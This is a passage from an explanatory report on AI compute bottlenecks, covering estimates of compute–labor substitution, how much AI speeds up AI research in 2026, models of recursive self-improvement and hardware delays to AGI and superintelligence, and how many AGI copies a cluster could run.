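In the worked example, even a twofold speed-up in algorithmic progress would cut the delay from slower hardware growth from 17 months to 7. Algorithms would improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, so developers would reach the target in 2.6 years if hardware grew fourfold a year and in 3.2 years if it grew twofold. But if algorithmic progress still slowed in proportion to hardware growth, the target would take 5.1 years and the delay would be 2.6 years.

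### Conflicting estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by using much more compute per employee, as they would if compute and labor could easily replace each other, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58. On this evidence, AI researchers could make up for a shortage of hardware.

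But AI models also grew during those years, so an experiment close to the size of the best models took more compute. Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, replacing a company's total compute with the number of such experiments it could run, and got an elasticity of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

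The two estimates have different implications for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster without new hardware. With an elasticity of 2.58, an explosion could happen if AI improved fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. With an elasticity near zero, it would require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improved. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion.

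The data can't settle the matter, because they include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and much of the pay data is estimated. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later figures for that year imply that it was about nine times training compute. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, both estimates could be wrong, and the one based on experiments could be badly wrong.

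Davidson thinks compute will be a weaker bottleneck than most economic estimates suggest. He explains why in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same hardware.
- Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer experiments near the size of the largest models than it could ten years ago. Algorithms have kept improving anyway.
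- Economists estimate the elasticity in industries such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labor to equipment might vary twofold. AI could increase research labor many thousandfold.
- Those estimates cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers guessed, at the median, that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best.

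The argument about large experiments is weaker than it looks. The leading companies have taken a larger share of the world's compute, so the number of large experiments each can run may have fallen much less than the worldwide total. Small experiments can also be misleading, as OpenAI found with GPT-4.5.

Davidson also gives the bottleneck some weight. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion (a 100,000-fold gain in effective compute within a year on existing hardware) at 10–40%. Such a gain would take developers past the 10,000-fold target without new power plants. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected abundant AI labor to make progress perhaps 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very unsure. They also expected experiment time to remain a limit.

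Research labor may hit limits even if there is enough compute. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second factory doubles output, but a second research team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. A million AI researchers would have to divide their work well to avoid repeating each other. Tadepalli's model allows for this duplication but leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether those shortages would prevent an explosion.

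The AI Futures Project's model includes experimental compute. In its typical case, once AI does all the research, better research taste alone isn't enough to keep progress accelerating, and each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In mid-2026 the project began to simulate the training of each new AI model, because a better algorithm is useful only after a company has trained a model with it. This change somewhat slowed progress after the Automated Coder.

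### How much AI speeds up AI research in 2026

AI is already speeding up AI research, but probably not enough to make up for a lasting hardware shortage. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more compute or human researchers. It measures AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

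Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% increase in research productivity for each point on the index. At that rate, a model that scored ten points higher would make AI research four times as productive. They estimate that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so a ten-point gain would make research only 2.4 times as productive. The 9% estimate is rough because it is based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. But it has been rising, so they don't rule out reaching the threshold in the near future.

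Surveys at Anthropic suggest that the effect is growing quickly. In September 2025, the median heavy user of Claude Code reported being 1.25 times as productive with AI. By April 2026, staff using a newer model, Mythos Preview, reported being four times as productive on average. The surveys covered different groups, and Kokotajlo thinks employees probably overestimate the benefit. A METR study found that AI made people only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

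Coding is also only part of research. Even if AI made all research labor four times as productive, research on fixed hardware would speed up only 1.6-fold with an elasticity of 0.5.

Benchmarks don't give a clear answer either. METR (2026) notes that most tests of AI research don't compare AI with people, or compare it only with people who had 8 or 40 hours. The problems are often simpler than those at the frontier, so an agent could do well on them without being able to improve a company's highly tuned methods. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts in research taste on problems with checkable answers. But reviewers clearly rejected the open-ended research papers that AI agents wrote for Kapoor and his co-authors. AI may therefore speed up the easily checked parts of research well before it can replace whole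 teams.

### When infrastructure delays AGI, and when it delays what follows

AI software could be ready for AGI before there is enough hardware to run it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats this as a separate matter from whether AI research is self-amplifying. He judges the latter by a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

reproduction number = gain × share that gets through ÷ growing difficulty

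The gain is how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity. The share is the part of that gain that gets through testing, training and deployment to the next model, and the difficulty is how much harder further progress gets. The number is the gain times the share, divided by the difficulty. With a gain of 3, a share of one half and a difficulty of 2, it is 0.75, so the effect of each improvement fades. If the share were 90%, it would be 1.35 and improvements would build on each other. In this model, adding compute speeds up progress but doesn't by itself change the number.

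Burtsev then adds a limit on hardware. He compares the compute available when the software is ready for AGI with the compute that AGI requires, and tries ratios of 8, 2 and 0.75. He assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI and that available compute grows by about 28% a year. In his main scenario, superintelligence would follow AGI after about 12 years if hardware were unlimited. The delays work out roughly as follows:

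| Available ÷ required compute | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | None | None |
| 2 | None | 4 years |
| 0.75 | 1 year | 8 years |

With a ratio of 2, there is plenty of hardware for AGI, but the requirement then grows faster than the supply. A serious shortage can therefore appear after AGI without having delayed it.

Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the idea, and 28% is far below the current growth of AI compute. If compute doubled every year, a ratio of 0.75 would delay AGI by only five months, and none of the three ratios would delay superintelligence. But the calculation leaves out how scarce compute would affect research. If companies also had to cut experiments, the software would be ready later and the delays would be longer.

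### One AGI or millions of copies

A company that can train an AGI will probably have enough hardware to run many copies of it, because it can run them on the training cluster once training ends. If each copy needs the equivalent of ten H100s, or about 14 kilowatts with cooling, a 10 GW cluster could run about 700,000 copies. That is far more than the number of researchers at any AI company, although the copies' experiments would need some of the same chips.

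Replacing a large part of the workforce would take much more power. At 14 kilowatts each, 100 million copies would need 1,400 GW, more than the capacity of all American power plants. Better methods and chips would reduce that requirement quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If the power needed fell as fast, 100 million copies would need only about 22 GW after three years. But companies might use the savings to run larger models instead.

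AGI could also help build its own infrastructure. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects progress after the Automated Coder to be faster than the model predicts, partly because AI would speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Factories take longer to change than software, but he thinks even a year of such help could make a substantial difference.

Until that happens, slower hardware growth would reduce the number of copies much more than it would delay the first one. Even with no gain in efficiency, hardware that grows fourfold a year can support 64 times as many copies after three years, while hardware that doubles each year can support eight times as many.
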